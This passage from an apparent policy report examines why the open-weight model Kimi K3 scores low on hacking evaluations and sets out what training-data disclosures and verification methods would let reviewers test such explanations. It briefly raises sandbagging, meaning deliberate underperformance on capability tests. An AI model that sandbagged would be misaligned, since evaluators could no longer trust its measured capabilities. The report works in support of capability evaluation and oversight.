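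ExploitBench scores also differ slightly between assessments. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% in CAISI's own assessment and 24.4% in the joint one. If GPT-5.5's score would have risen by as much, K3's gap against it would grow to about 0.7.

The institutes could run only some of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted K3 at the time, and they based K3's overall hacking rating on ExploitBench alone. They published no comparison of different token budgets and no results from further training. K3 finished the network in one of its ten attempts, so its average of 17 steps combines very different results. TechInformed adds that the steps are unequal, since the later ones need longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge. A model that stalls halfway could lack either persistence or knowledge.

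### Did K3 copy a model that wouldn't hack?

The Decoder suggests that *distillation* may explain the difference. In distillation, a developer sends many tasks to an existing model, the teacher, and trains a new model, the student, to produce similar answers. Distillation is cheap, and many developers use it on their own models. But the student can learn only what the teacher's answers contain. Anthropic uses filters on its Claude models to block advanced requests about attacking software, so Claude's answers would include plenty of programming but few exploits. A student trained mostly on those answers would do well on general tests but badly on ExploitBench, even if no one had intended that result.

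The idea depends on Moonshot having trained K3 on Claude's answers, which is disputed. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, alleged that Moonshot had targeted Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's most powerful model, through large-scale distillation (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Forkast reports that Anthropic had already complained publicly of about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and 16 million exchanges aimed at its models, and that Moonshot did not respond to inquiries about the allegation or how it had trained K3. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that researchers pointed to a lack of evidence, and that some credited K3's own technical innovations.

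The mechanism is plausible, and Moonshot's model card contains some evidence for it. One of the company's internal coding tests includes security tasks. When Moonshot ran Claude Fable 5 on it, the model refused one of the 80 tasks and hit a "fallback" on 13 others, which presumably means that a safety filter handed the work to a weaker model. Anyone collecting Fable 5's answers would therefore have lost some of the security material but kept 66 of the 80 tasks, although a filter is most likely to stop the hardest exploits.

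In the same footnote, Moonshot notes that Fable 5 also hit fallbacks on 35% of the long programming jobs in SWE-Marathon, which may have lowered its score. If filters lower rivals' coding scores, K3 looks closer to the frontier than it is, and its weakness in hacking looks larger by comparison.

The dates are evidence against the conjecture as a full explanation. Moonshot's models were behind in hacking before they could have been trained on Fable 5's answers. When CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, it found only a modest improvement over an earlier DeepSeek model, and the small size of the gain was most evident in hacking and mathematics. For K3, Moonshot would have had to collect Fable 5's answers and train on them before the launch on 16 July, so the later Fable 5 became available, the less of K3's training it could have affected.

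If the teacher was an older Claude, its own weakness at writing exploits could explain why they are missing, even without filters. Anthropic at first restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners, and the Claude models publicly available early that spring, such as Opus 4.6, could rarely write a working exploit for a student to copy. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 38% on ExploitBench, not far above K3's 32%.

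Moonshot's own technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), points to a different kind of distillation. It describes reinforcement learning across general, agentic and coding tasks. According to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, Moonshot trained nine teacher models of its own, one for each of these areas at each of three levels of reasoning effort, and then distilled them into K3. Security isn't one of the three areas, though coding tasks could include some of it. This doesn't rule out earlier training on another company's outputs, which a developer accused of copying would be unlikely to disclose. But a simpler possible explanation for the gap is that the in-house teachers had little training in writing exploits and so passed little of that skill on to K3.

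The Decoder argues that the institutes' results support its reading, since the institutes had to switch off the US models' safeguards to reveal these skills. That shows the skills were hard to copy through a public interface, but not that Moonshot copied anything else. A developer that trained on ordinary code without copying would have produced much the same scores.

### Which causes the evidence excludes

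Refusal cannot be the main cause of K3's low scores, because in the institutes' tests its safeguards did not stop it from attempting either exploits or attacks on the network.

K3 does not completely lack the skill that ExploitBench tests. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports tests on a copy of K3 that the firm ran itself. K3 solved short browser exploitation and memory corruption tasks, which are close to what ExploitBench requires. It was the first open-weight model to solve any of Irregular's long attack scenarios, though it solved none of the hardest challenges, which use real targets. Irregular concludes that K3 trails the best closed models more in keeping a long operation on track than in basic security knowledge.

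K3's results on ordinary programming are evidence against that reading. In Moonshot's own tests, K3 scored 42% on SWE-Marathon and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 39%, so K3 seems to be as persistent as Sol on long software jobs. Yet K3 finished the simulated network, a long attack, once in ten attempts, and Sol finished it seven times. K3 therefore probably lacks something specific to attacking, perhaps practice in recovering when an exploit fails. This is the best evidence in K3's case for an explanation based on training, but it would be stronger if someone other than Moonshot had run SWE-Marathon, which the company had adapted to its own hardware.

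Deliberate removal is unlikely for this version. Moonshot publicised the removal it carried out for K3.1 Pro and would have had the same reason to announce one in July.

K3's low hacking score could still reflect a general lag. K3 averaged 17 steps on the network, one more than Opus 4.6, which puts it about five months behind on that test. That is similar to GLM-5.2's lag in hacking, and shorter than the six to ten months that UK AISI measured for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. By Moonshot's figures, K3's general lag is much shorter, because it is nearly level with a US model released in June. But CAISI's tests put DeepSeek V4 Pro six months further behind than DeepSeek's own figures did. If Moonshot's figures understate K3's general lag by a similar amount, K3 is no further behind in hacking than it is overall. Moonshot acknowledges in its technical report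 that K3 trails Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall.

The public tests provide no evidence about sandbagging and little about elicitation. Irregular used a different setup and different tasks, so its results can't show whether the institutes elicited K3's full ability on ExploitBench. Moonshot has published K3's weights, so an outside team could check by briefly training the model on exploit development and measuring how fast its score rises, though few teams could afford to train a model with 2.8 trillion parameters.

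## What a developer would have to disclose

Moonshot AI has published K3's weights, a technical report and dozens of benchmark scores, and outsiders still can't tell whether training explains its low hacking score. Premise 4 is that the developer did train the model in the way it describes, and usually only the developer has the records. Seven disclosures would help a reviewer judge it:

1. Token counts for narrow subjects, such as virology or exploit development, at each stage of training, with the number of repetitions.
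2. What the developer filtered out, and why.
3. An inventory of RL environments by subject, number of tasks and share of compute.
4. The share of the training data that came from other models.
5. Hazard and general scores at successive checkpoints (copies of the model saved at different points in training).
6. Small training runs that vary the mixture.
7. A prediction of the hazard score, recorded before testing.

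The training records are directly relevant to premise 4. The scores, experiments and prediction help connect those records to the low score. A developer could report any of these accurately and still mislead people, so the details of each disclosure matter.

### Token counts

Suppose a developer trains one model on 15 trillion tokens, of which 1.5% are biomedical text, and its successor on 20 trillion, of which 1% are. The developer could truthfully say that it cut the biomedical share by a third, but the number of biomedical tokens fell by only 11%, from 225 billion to 200 billion.

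The smaller share probably wouldn't have much effect. Under Dai and Zheng's formula, with the same exponent as before ($b = 1$), a new model of the same size would get about 18% less far down its list of biomedical facts than its predecessor, and one 50% larger would get 22% further. OpenAI's much bigger cut to gpt-oss's biology data seems to have made little difference. If the hypothetical successor scored far lower on a biology test, the smaller share would explain little of the drop.

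The biomedical total could also hide a real cause. Suppose the old model's 225 billion tokens included 9 billion on virology methods, and the developer cut those to 0.4 billion. Biomedical exposure would still be down by 11%, but exposure to virology methods would be down by 96%. The counts need to be about as narrow as the hazard test whose results they are supposed to explain.

Repetition complicates the comparison further. If the old model was trained on 75 billion distinct tokens three times each and the new one on 200 billion distinct tokens once, the new model was trained on fewer tokens in total but much more distinct biology text. It's hard to say which would have learned more, since Gu and colleagues found that small models memorised more when trained on fewer facts repeated more often.

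An accurate count can also mislead if it covers only the latest stage of training. Kimi Team's *Kimi K2.5* (2026), on one of Moonshot's earlier models, gives about 15 trillion tokens for the main stage of training on text and images together. But that stage started from a nearly finished copy of Kimi K2, which had already trained on about 15 trillion tokens of text. Counting only the newer run would leave out about half of the tokens the model had trained on.

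Tokens aren't a standard unit either. Motif Technologies' *Motif 3* (2026) describes a South Korean model trained on about 12.5 trillion tokens, which would be more than 15 trillion with other developers' tokenizers (the programs that divide text into tokens). Motif's tokenizer fits about 21% more English into each token than the one OpenAI used for GPT-4o, but only 4% more code. Code would therefore make up a larger share of the tokens in the same documents with Motif's tokenizer than with OpenAI's. Developers could avoid this problem by also reporting bytes.

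The share of code a developer reports also depends on how it categorizes the data. SK Telecom's *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), on another large South Korean model, breaks down the second stage of pretraining by language and by content. Code makes up 7% of the mixture in the first breakdown and 19% in the second, presumably because the second includes prose about programming. A developer could accurately report whichever figure suited its argument.

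SK Telecom's models also show that the total number of training tokens can say little about a model's skills. SK Telecom trained A.X K2 on about 8.5 trillion tokens, down from about 10 trillion for its predecessor, yet the score on GPQA Diamond rose from 76.4% to 85.6%. The new model is larger, and SK Telecom credits much of the improvement to better data selection.

### Filtering, practice tasks and data from other models

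A developer should report how many tokens its filters removed from each relevant subject, at which stage, and why. The reason matters because a quality filter can accidentally weaken the same dangerous skills that a safety filter is meant to weaken. SK Telecom had about 16.2 trillion tokens available but could train on only about half of them, so it scored documents for educational value and, in later stages, difficulty. It set a lower bar in fields with a lot of rare knowledge. A developer that used the same bar for every field might remove many informal forum posts about laboratory work.

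A developer could truthfully say "We removed dangerous virology" even if its filter caught only a tenth of it, so the developer should also estimate how much got through. The statement could also be true of pretraining but not of later stages. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) says that the company uses specialised models to generate extra data in domains where training data is scarce. Nothing suggests that OpenAI used this to refill a subject it had filtered for safety. But one team at a developer could filter virology papers out of the web data, and another could later have a model write biology exercises without knowing what had been removed.

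For reinforcement learning, an inventory needs to include both the number of tasks and their share of compute, because some tasks take far longer than others. Motif Technologies allowed attempts of up to 8,000 tokens in some domains and up to 192,000 in others. A small number of long security tasks could therefore use more training compute than thousands of short questions.

The inventory should also count only tasks the model could learn from. Before training, Motif Technologies had the model attempt each candidate task four to eight times, then dropped those it never solved and those it solved too reliably. A developer could start with a thousand virology tasks and end up training on twenty. If it listed all thousand, a reviewer would think the model had been trained extensively on virology and still failed to learn it.

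Labels are probably the biggest problem with these inventories. Coding collections such as Terminal-Bench can include some security work, so a developer could train on similar tasks and truthfully report using no "security" environments. It would be more useful to label each task by the skills it exercises, such as finding a memory error or writing an exploit.

The share of training data that comes from other models matters because a model trained on another's answers can pick up a skill its developer never set out to teach, or miss one that its teacher refused to demonstrate. A percentage of all tokens would understate this influence. SK Telecom's fine-tuning data, for example, comes to about 61 billion tokens, less than 1% of the 8.2 trillion in pretraining. With those proportions, a developer could have another model write every fine-tuning answer and still accurately report that over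 99% of its training tokens came from elsewhere. Developers should therefore give the share for each stage and name the teacher models. Kimi Team names Kimi K2 and K2 Thinking as sources of fine-tuning answers. It also lists a group of in-house expert models without naming them, and any of these could have been an expert in security.

Other models can also influence training without contributing any text to it. During part of A.X K2's reinforcement learning, a judge model scored each answer using a reference answer from what SK Telecom calls a strong external model. If that external model refused biology questions or answered them badly, the judge could reward similar behaviour. A developer should therefore list the models that graded answers as well as those that wrote them.

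### Scores, experiments and predictions

Scores from successive checkpoints can show when a gap opened. If a model's biology score keeps up with its general score throughout pretraining but falls behind during reinforcement learning, the choice of practice tasks is a likely cause. If the biology score lags from early in pretraining, the pretraining data mixture is a more likely cause. A sudden drop after safety training suggests that refusals are lowering the score.

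Developers already save the checkpoints they would need. Anthropic takes snapshots of its models at various points in training, though the results in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview come from the final snapshot unless the card states otherwise. Microsoft repeats its general benchmarks at four points during training. A multiple-choice biology test would be easy to run at the same points, but long tests that involve tools would be harder to run on the early checkpoints.

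Changing the prompts or token budget between checkpoints could create a false pattern, so a developer should use the same setup for all of them where it can. Training can also branch into several models. Motif Technologies trained seven specialist teachers from one checkpoint, then trained that checkpoint to imitate them all. If one of the teachers had been good at hacking but the final model hadn't learned the skill, the final model's scores wouldn't reveal this, so a developer that trains this way should report the teachers' scores as well.

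A developer can test premise 2 on its own data with small training runs. In the invented example, it could train two small models that differ only in the share of biomedical data they were trained on, 1% and 1.5%, and give both the same biology test. If they scored about the same, the developer would have to look for another explanation.

Such experiments are easy to misread. Kimi Team trained one model with 10% visual data throughout, another with 20% from halfway through, and a third with 50% in the last fifth of training. Visual data made up a tenth of the total in all three, because the higher shares applied for less of the training. The models scored 45.5, 43.9 and 43.1 for knowledge from text. These scores reflect the timing and concentration of visual data, not the effect of using more images overall. Someone who saw only the percentages would probably misread the scores as evidence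 that more images crowd out textual knowledge.

A developer could also run twenty experiments and publish only the three that support its explanation, so reviewers should see every experiment. The experiments should cover several model sizes and include repeats from different random starting points. Even a well-run set would only show how the data mixture affects small models before post-training.

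The developer should also record its predictions before testing, because people can usually find something in a model's training to explain whatever score it gets. It should name the tests, predict a range for each, and include some on which it expects no deficit. For example, it might predict that a code-heavy model will score 0.2 to 0.4 below expectations, in log-odds, on rare virology facts, and no lower than expected on DNA design. If the model then did badly at DNA design, that would cast doubt on the developer's explanation.

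The predicted range has to be narrow enough that the result could plausibly fall outside it; "somewhere between 0 and 2" would fit almost any result. The prediction is also less informative if the developer has already seen scores from an earlier checkpoint, so the developer should disclose those scores. Ideally, the people running the test wouldn't know the prediction, so that it couldn't affect how hard they tried.

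### What developers publish now

A.X K2's report has one of the more detailed mixture tables for a recent large model. The table below shows some of its categories. The last column, calculated from the shares and the length of each stage, is approximate because SK Telecom reports the mixture it planned and stopped the first stage before using all the data.

| Category | Stage 1 (6.4 trillion tokens) | Stage 2 (1.4 trillion) | Final long-context training (0.14 trillion) | Approximate total across all stages |
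|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web | 69.9% | 25.8% | 10.5% | 4.9 trillion |
| Academic papers | 16.7% | 14.6% | 5.9% | 1.3 trillion |
| Code | 8.6% | 18.8% | 7.7% | 0.84 trillion |
| Books | 0.7% | 3.7% | 1.5% | 0.10 trillion |
| STEM | Not tracked | 5.5% | 2.3% | 0.09 trillion |

This is enough to rule out some explanations. If SK Telecom claimed that A.X K2 was weak in science because it had trained mostly on code, the table would contradict it, since the model saw about 1.5 times as many tokens from academic papers as from code. Over 80% of the tokens from papers came in the first stage, so looking only at the fall in their share of the mixture across stages, from 17% to 6%, could make the model's science training seem smaller than it was.

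Readers can't use the table to check a claim about virology or security, because neither has its own category. If virology made up 0.1% of the text in the "academic papers" category, the model would have been trained on 1.3 billion tokens of it from this source, and at 1% the figure would be 13 billion. The category also contains some legal documents and patents.

SK Telecom could probably disclose more without much extra work. From the second stage onwards, it sorted documents into 14 fields, including biology, chemistry and medicine, to set its quality thresholds, but the report doesn't give the share of text in each. These fields would still be too broad to isolate virology, and security would presumably fall under "IT". To measure these topics separately, a developer would need to run a narrower classifier over the data, which takes little compute compared with training the model.

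The fine-tuning data has the same limitation, with categories such as "knowledge / science" and "code". A developer should report each category's share of both examples and tokens, since the two can differ. Here, mathematics accounts for 8% of the examples but 28% of the tokens, because worked solutions are long. For reinforcement learning, SK Telecom lists four groups of prompts (following instructions, human preference, using tools, and safety) and a total of about 100,000 prompts, but not how many belong to each group.

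Motif Technologies gives fewer percentages but names more of its sources. General web documents are the largest part of the corpus, followed by science and technical text, code, synthetic questions and answers, and mathematics, but Motif doesn't state the amounts. The proportions changed at every step of training, so a single set of percentages would have been only an average. About 70% of the corpus came from collections that NVIDIA has released publicly, which Motif lists by name. Anyone could search those collections for virology and learn more than they would from a table of broad categories. They still wouldn't know exactly which documents Motif filtered out or how often it used the rest.

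Motif's list of reinforcement learning tasks is also too coarse. It groups 13 domains under six of its teachers, including one for "code and science" and one for using tools in a terminal. Security could be part of either. The report doesn't give task counts or show how compute was divided between subjects.

The leading closed developers publish much less. The data and training section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has only a few general sentences on diverse datasets, filtering and reinforcement learning. Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI attributes the model's better alignment partly to changes in the composition of its pretraining data. Attributing a low biology score to pretraining data would be the same kind of claim, and the data section gives no figures that would let a reader assess either.

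OpenAI's public summary of the training content lists academic, research and patent repositories and community sites among the most relevant websites. SecureBio thinks models learn virology know-how from much the same kinds of places, so the summary would be evidence against a claim that the model had never encountered the subject. But it has no breakdown by subject, and OpenAI notes that the same information applies to all later releases in the model's lifecycle, so a reader couldn't use it to find out what changed between releases.

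Anthropic describes the data for Claude Mythos Preview as a "proprietary mix" of public information, public and private datasets, and synthetic data. It used the same phrase for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, lists both of those models' training data and methods as undisclosed. Readers therefore can't compare the data mixtures of successive Claude models, which they would need to do to attribute a model's weakness in a skill to its training.

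The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies on how much they disclose about their main models, found the same pattern more widely. The average score in its December 2025 edition was about 40 out of 100, down from 58 the year before. Training data was one of the areas where companies disclosed least. IBM scored 95, so extensive disclosure is possible, at least for a company that isn't competing to have the most capable model.

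### What laws and standards ask for

Several rules now require developers to disclose some information about training data or safety tests, but none requires token counts for a subject as narrow as virology.

| Rule or standard | Who sees the information | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| EU summary of training content | The public | Broad size ranges, types of source, use of synthetic data |
| EU Model Documentation Form | Regulators on request, with some parts for companies that build on the model | Total amount of data, its origin and general scope |
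| Safety reports under the EU code | The EU's AI Office, with public summaries where necessary | Risk assessment, and a high-level account of training and how it differs from that of the developer's other models |
| California's AB 2013 | The public | High-level summary of datasets, including sources, size, and the purpose of any cleaning |
| California's SB 53 | The public, with redactions | Safety framework and summaries of risk assessments |
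| STREAM | The public | How the developer ran and interpreted chemical and biological tests |

The EU summary is mainly for people whose work might be in the training data. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, its purpose is to increase transparency and help those with legitimate interests, such as copyright holders, exercise their rights. The Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) aims for a summary that is comprehensive rather than technically detailed, and takes trade secrets into account. Although a publisher can use the summary to look for its own website, a reviewer can't use it to compare how much biology two models were trained on.

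The summary gives the size of the training data only in coarse ranges. For text, a developer ticks one of three boxes, the highest being "more than 10 trillion tokens". Both models in the invented example fall in that range, as would a third model trained on 20 trillion tokens with no biology. The European Commission calls the template a "common minimal baseline", and a developer could voluntarily add counts by subject.

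Developers who fill in the *Model Documentation Form*, part of the EU's voluntary code, report the total number of tokens or other units to at most two significant figures. This is too imprecise to help, because a reported total of 15 trillion could be anything from 14.5 to 15.5 trillion. That range of a trillion tokens is more than four times all the biomedical text in the invented example. Regulators also have to request the form and state their legal basis and purpose, so a developer can complete it without any regulator reading it.

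The *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* leaves the extra documentation for models that pose systemic risks to the code's safety chapter. The safety chapter comes closest to what premise 4 needs. A developer that signs the code must give the AI Office a high-level description of a model's training method and data, including how they differ from those of its other models. It must also justify its decision that the risks are acceptable and identify foreseeable conditions in which that justification would no longer hold. If the justification depends on a lack of biology training, further training in biology is an obvious condition to list. But a description as vague as "a greater emphasis on code" might meet the "high-level" requirement, and it would be compatible with cutting biomedical text by either 11% or 96%.

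California's AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their datasets. They can give sizes as general ranges. They must also say whether they cleaned or modified the data, and why, so a safety filter should appear in the summary, though perhaps only as a phrase like "filtered for quality and safety".

SB 53, which took effect at the same time, applies to frontier models and doesn't require developers to disclose training data. The largest developers have to publish a safety framework and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk for each new frontier model. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they are reasonable and made in good faith. A developer that blamed a low biology score on missing data, while knowing that the model had trained on plenty of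 it, would risk legal trouble as well as its reputation. The exception would probably protect a developer that believed its explanation but had never checked it closely.

STREAM, a voluntary standard that researchers proposed in 2025, covers hazard tests in much more detail than any of these laws. A developer following it would report which version of the model it tested, how it elicited the model's abilities, how people score on the same questions, and what results would have changed its conclusion. Such a report would help a great deal with premises 1 and 3. But because STREAM covers the reporting of tests, a developer could meet it in full without disclosing anything about the training mixture.

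### Trade secrets and dangerous details

Developers have good reasons not to publish everything on the list. Competitors could copy a published data mixture without running the many expensive experiments it took to get right. A detailed list of sources could also help someone suing the developer over copyright. Companies with the strongest models have the most to lose from disclosure, which may be why smaller developers trying to attract attention publish more.

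But to support a training explanation, a developer would have to disclose only a small part of the recipe. In the invented example, the developer could announce that the new model was trained on 89% as many biomedical tokens as the old one, and 4% as many on virology methods. Competitors would not learn the size of the corpus, its sources, or its share of code. The developer would also have to define "virology methods" and use the same definition for both models, but that would reveal little.

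The developer can also choose not to offer the explanation. If it prefers to keep its data mixture private, it can leave the low score unexplained, and reviewers can judge the model on its other results. But it can't reasonably expect them to lower their estimate of the risk because of facts it won't share.

The other objection is that disclosure could help people who want to build a dangerous model. The risk varies a lot between items on the list. A token count for virology is fairly harmless, since anyone could guess that training on virology text teaches a model virology. An inventory that describes individual tasks is more sensitive. An attacker would probably benefit most from the results of small training runs that show which kinds of text raise a hazard score most, because the attacker would not have to run those experiments.

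Disclosing how data was filtered is awkward for the same reason, particularly if the developer releases the weights. An attacker could use a precise description of the missing documents to decide what to train the model on next, and that training might work better than the reinforcement learning that Wallace and colleagues tried. A developer can reduce this risk by publishing the filter's purpose and the number of tokens removed while keeping its keywords and lists of papers private.

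Confidential disclosure mostly resolves both objections. A developer could publish its general explanation, its prediction, and the change in exposure to each relevant subject, and show the detailed token counts, the inventory of environments and the mixture experiments only to a reviewer bound to secrecy. The EU's AI Act already requires officials to protect confidential information they receive from developers. SB 53 lets companies redact trade secrets and details that would threaten public safety, but they must describe and justify the redactions and keep the unredacted version for five years.

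Under this arrangement, other researchers can't see the evidence to check it for mistakes, and several developers could give different reviewers incompatible definitions of "biology" without anyone noticing. A developer that picks and pays its own reviewer may also pick a lenient one. The reviewer should at least be free to publish which of the seven items it saw, which it asked for and didn't get, and whether it agrees with the explanation. If the public learns only that "an independent expert reviewed our training data", it can't tell whether the expert examined the token counts closely or only saw a slide presentation.

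## How a reviewer could check the disclosures

Suppose the invented developer says it cut its training text on virology methods from 9 billion tokens in the old model to 0.4 billion in the new one, and that this explains the new model's low virology score. The reviewer's main worry is that most of the text is still in the training data. In that case something else is keeping the score down, and the skill may reappear after release. How well a reviewer can test the claim depends on what the developer lets them see.

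### With public access only

Companies often publish their tokenizers, because customers use them to estimate costs. Most developers build a tokenizer with byte-pair encoding. A program finds the most common pair of neighbouring symbols in a sample of text, merges it into a new token, and repeats this tens of thousands of times. The published tokenizer lists the merges in order. Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Data Mixture Inference* how to infer from that order the mixture of text in the sample.

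Each merge must have joined the most common pair at that point. If category $i$ makes up a share $\alpha_i$ of the sample, then

$$\sum_i \alpha_i\, c_{i,m} \;\ge\; \sum_i \alpha_i\, c_{i,p}$$

Here $m$ is the pair that the program merged next, $p$ is any other pair, and $c_{i,p}$ is how often $p$ occurs in reference text from category $i$ after the earlier merges. Suppose "th" occurs 30 times per thousand words of English and 5 times per thousand words of Python, while "se" occurs 10 and 25 times. If the program merged "th" first, the sample must have been at least half English. Thousands of merges each give a limit like this. The reference text never matches the sample exactly, so a computer looks for the shares that violate the limits least.

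Going by the published mean squared errors, the typical error in tests on known mixtures of five languages was about 0.02 percentage points. It was about 1.3 points for mixtures of five kinds of data (web pages, books, code, academic papers and Wikipedia), because English text uses much the same words whatever its source. Unsuitable reference text also increases the error. When Hayase and colleagues used Wikipedia to analyse tokenizers built from general web pages in ten languages, the error rose from about 0.015 points to 1.7.

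An error of 1.3 points is small enough for checking a claim about code, but too large for checking one about virology methods, which made up only 0.06% of the old model's data. More seriously, a developer can build the tokenizer from different text than it uses to train the model. Hayase and colleagues estimated that books made up 23% of the sample behind the original LLaMA tokenizer, but Meta reported 4.5% for the model's training data. For Llama 3, Meta extended an OpenAI tokenizer with 27,744 merges, which seem to come from text that was 48% non-English and 30% code. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives 8% multilingual text and 17% code for the model's training data.

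If a tokenizer's merges came almost entirely from prose, that could cast doubt on a developer's claim to have designed the model around code from the start. The tokenizer would not reflect any changes the developer made after finalizing it, including everything in post-training.

A model's own output gives more direct evidence. In *LLMSurgeon*, Luo, Cui and colleagues (2026) had models write freely from neutral prompts and used a classifier to sort the text by category. Classifiers make systematic mistakes, such as labelling some book text as web text, so the researchers measured these mistakes on documents of known origin and corrected for them. If $\pi$ is the mixture of categories and $C_{ij}$ is the average probability that the classifier gives to category $j$ for text from category $i$, then the classifier's average output is $\bar{p} \approx C^{\top}\pi$, which can be solved numerically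 for $\pi$.

With six broad categories, the estimates overlapped the true mixture by 94–95% for three of four models and by 79% for the fourth. The overlap fell to 62–66% with 17 categories and to 30% with 87 programming languages. The table shows the results for OLMo 3, an open model that Luo and colleagues set aside until they had settled their method.

| Category | True share | Estimated share |
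|---|---|---|
| Web | 76.9% | 75.4% |
| Books | 12.6% | 3.4% |
| Code | 7.1% | 12.4% |
| Stack Exchange | 2.6% | 0.4% |
| Scientific preprints | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| Wikipedia | 0.04% | 8.3% |

Nearly all of the 86% overall overlap comes from the web category. The estimate is about a ninth of the true figure for preprints and about 200 times the true figure for Wikipedia. A reviewer could use this method to reject a claim that a model learned mostly from code, but not to check any claim about virology.

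Luo and colleagues also warn that post-training can make a model's output less representative of its pretraining mixture, and most public models have had a lot of post-training. Related methods have similar limits. *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training* (2024) prompts the model with a random token and gets rough estimates. *Data Proportion Detection for Optimized Data Management for Large Language Models* (2024) adds a data mixing law of the same form as Ye's, so errors in the law's coefficients carry over to the estimate.

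For a narrow subject, the best public test is probably a new set of questions. The reviewer writes some on virology methods and some on a subject that the developer says it left alone, such as plant cell culture, matching them for format and obscurity. Both the old and new models answer all of them. In log-odds, the effect specific to virology is

$$(\text{new} - \text{old})_{\text{virology}} - (\text{new} - \text{old})_{\text{plants}}$$

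If the developer's account is right, the new model's performance should have dropped clearly more in virology than in the other subject. If it is equally worse at both, the cause is probably broader than missing virology text.

This test needs many questions. With 200 per subject and scores near 50%, the standard error is about 0.28, so only an effect of nearly 0.6 would be detectable. Detecting an effect of 0.2, close to the largest loss that code caused the five-billion-parameter model on knowledge tests, would take about 1,600 per subject. These figures treat all the answers as independent. Giving both models the same questions should reduce the error somewhat. The test also can't distinguish missing knowledge from refusals, since a developer that trains a model to refuse virology questions won't train it to refuse questions about plants.

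### With token probabilities or weights

A model that refuses to discuss a virology protocol still assigns a probability to every word in one. With access to those probabilities, a reviewer can measure how well the model predicts text from each subject. Tokenizers differ, so the fairest measure is bits per byte:

$$\frac{-\sum_t \log_2 p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})}{\text{number of bytes}}$$

A reviewer can check a developer's claim that it removed virology protocols from the pretraining data by measuring how well the model predicts protocols it has not seen, such as those in papers published after its training ended or those nobody has put online. The reviewer should test the base model, because post-training distorts the probabilities a model assigns to text. If the base model predicts these protocols about as well as a similar model that trained on plenty of virology protocols, the developer's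 claim is probably false.

Averaging the model's error over whole papers could hide a real gap, because most words in a virology paper are ordinary English. Suppose one token in fifty is part of a specialist detail, and the model's error on those tokens rises from 6 bits to 9. The average error per token would rise by only 0.06 bits. The reviewer should also score the tokens in these details separately, such as the name of a cell line or the temperature of an incubation.

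OpenAI has begun to publish a figure of this kind, with results for 13 base models. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes that developers adopt perplexity, another way of expressing prediction error, as a shared measure of progress. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that prediction error had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. But all the test text came from OpenAI's own codebase, so the figures can't show whether the models improved at biology. Measuring the same models on a dozen subjects would take little extra computing and be far more useful to a reviewer.

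A developer that won't share its weights could prove the result instead. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a protocol in which the developer first publishes a cryptographic commitment, which ties it to a set of weights without revealing them. The auditor chooses the test text only after that, so the developer can't adjust the model to suit it. The developer then computes the model's error on the text and supplies a *zero-knowledge proof*, which shows that the committed weights give this result while still keeping them secret.

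Generating a proof took 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters, and that covers only the main operations. If each 512-token passage took that long, 200 passages would take about seven hours, and frontier models are much larger. The proof also applies only to the sealed weights, so the auditor still has to check that these are the weights of the model the developer tested and released.

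Prediction error is a less useful measure of skill in hacking than in biology. A model that practised writing exploits during reinforcement learning could become much better at it without predicting security articles any better, and a test on the base model would miss any gains from that practice.

### With the data and logs

A reviewer who can search the training corpus can look for virology methods directly. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that searches the training data of the fully open OLMo models, which covers 4.6 trillion tokens from pretraining, mid-training and post-training. The system uses a sorted index of every position in the corpus. A program could find any phrase in a single sorted list of that size in about 42 steps, because each step halves what is left to search. The system takes about 4.5 seconds to trace a typical answer back to the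 training data.

A reviewer could search the training data for distinctive phrases from virology protocols, or check whether a model's correct answers appear there word for word. This would reveal a filter that let through far more than the developer thought. But the search finds only exact matches, so it would miss a paraphrased protocol. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables and found it ineffective on passages longer than 15 tokens. A match also doesn't prove that the model learned the fact from that document.

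The reviewer can check a token count by classifying a random sample of documents. If the new corpus of 20 trillion tokens contains 0.4 billion on virology methods, a sample of 100,000 documents of similar length should include about two on the subject. If all 9 billion are still there, the sample should include about 45.

The same approach works for RL environments. The reviewer should sample tasks in proportion to the compute they used, and read the model's attempts as well as the labels, since a task labeled "coding" may involve exploiting a memory error. If 1% of the compute went to such tasks, a sample of 300 would have only about a 5% chance of including none of them.

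These checks assume that the developer hands over the real corpus and complete logs. A dishonest developer could delete the virology papers from the copy it shows the reviewer. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) addresses this problem with a "proof of training data". The developer gives a trusted verifier its data, code and saved checkpoints, and the verifier checks whether that data could have produced those checkpoints.

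The verifier can retrain a few segments and compare the resulting weights with the next checkpoint. This is expensive, so Choi and colleagues added a cheaper test based on short-term memory. For a document $d$ and weights $W$, they define

$$\mathcal{M}(d, W) = \text{average error on unseen text} - \text{error on } d$$

A model's memory of a document is usually strongest just after it trains on that document, then fades. If the memory doesn't peak at the checkpoint where the developer says the model trained on the document, the training record may be false. The protocol also derives the order of the data from a cryptographic fingerprint of the whole dataset. Changing a single document would change the entire order, which makes it very hard to construct a second dataset that fits the same checkpoints.

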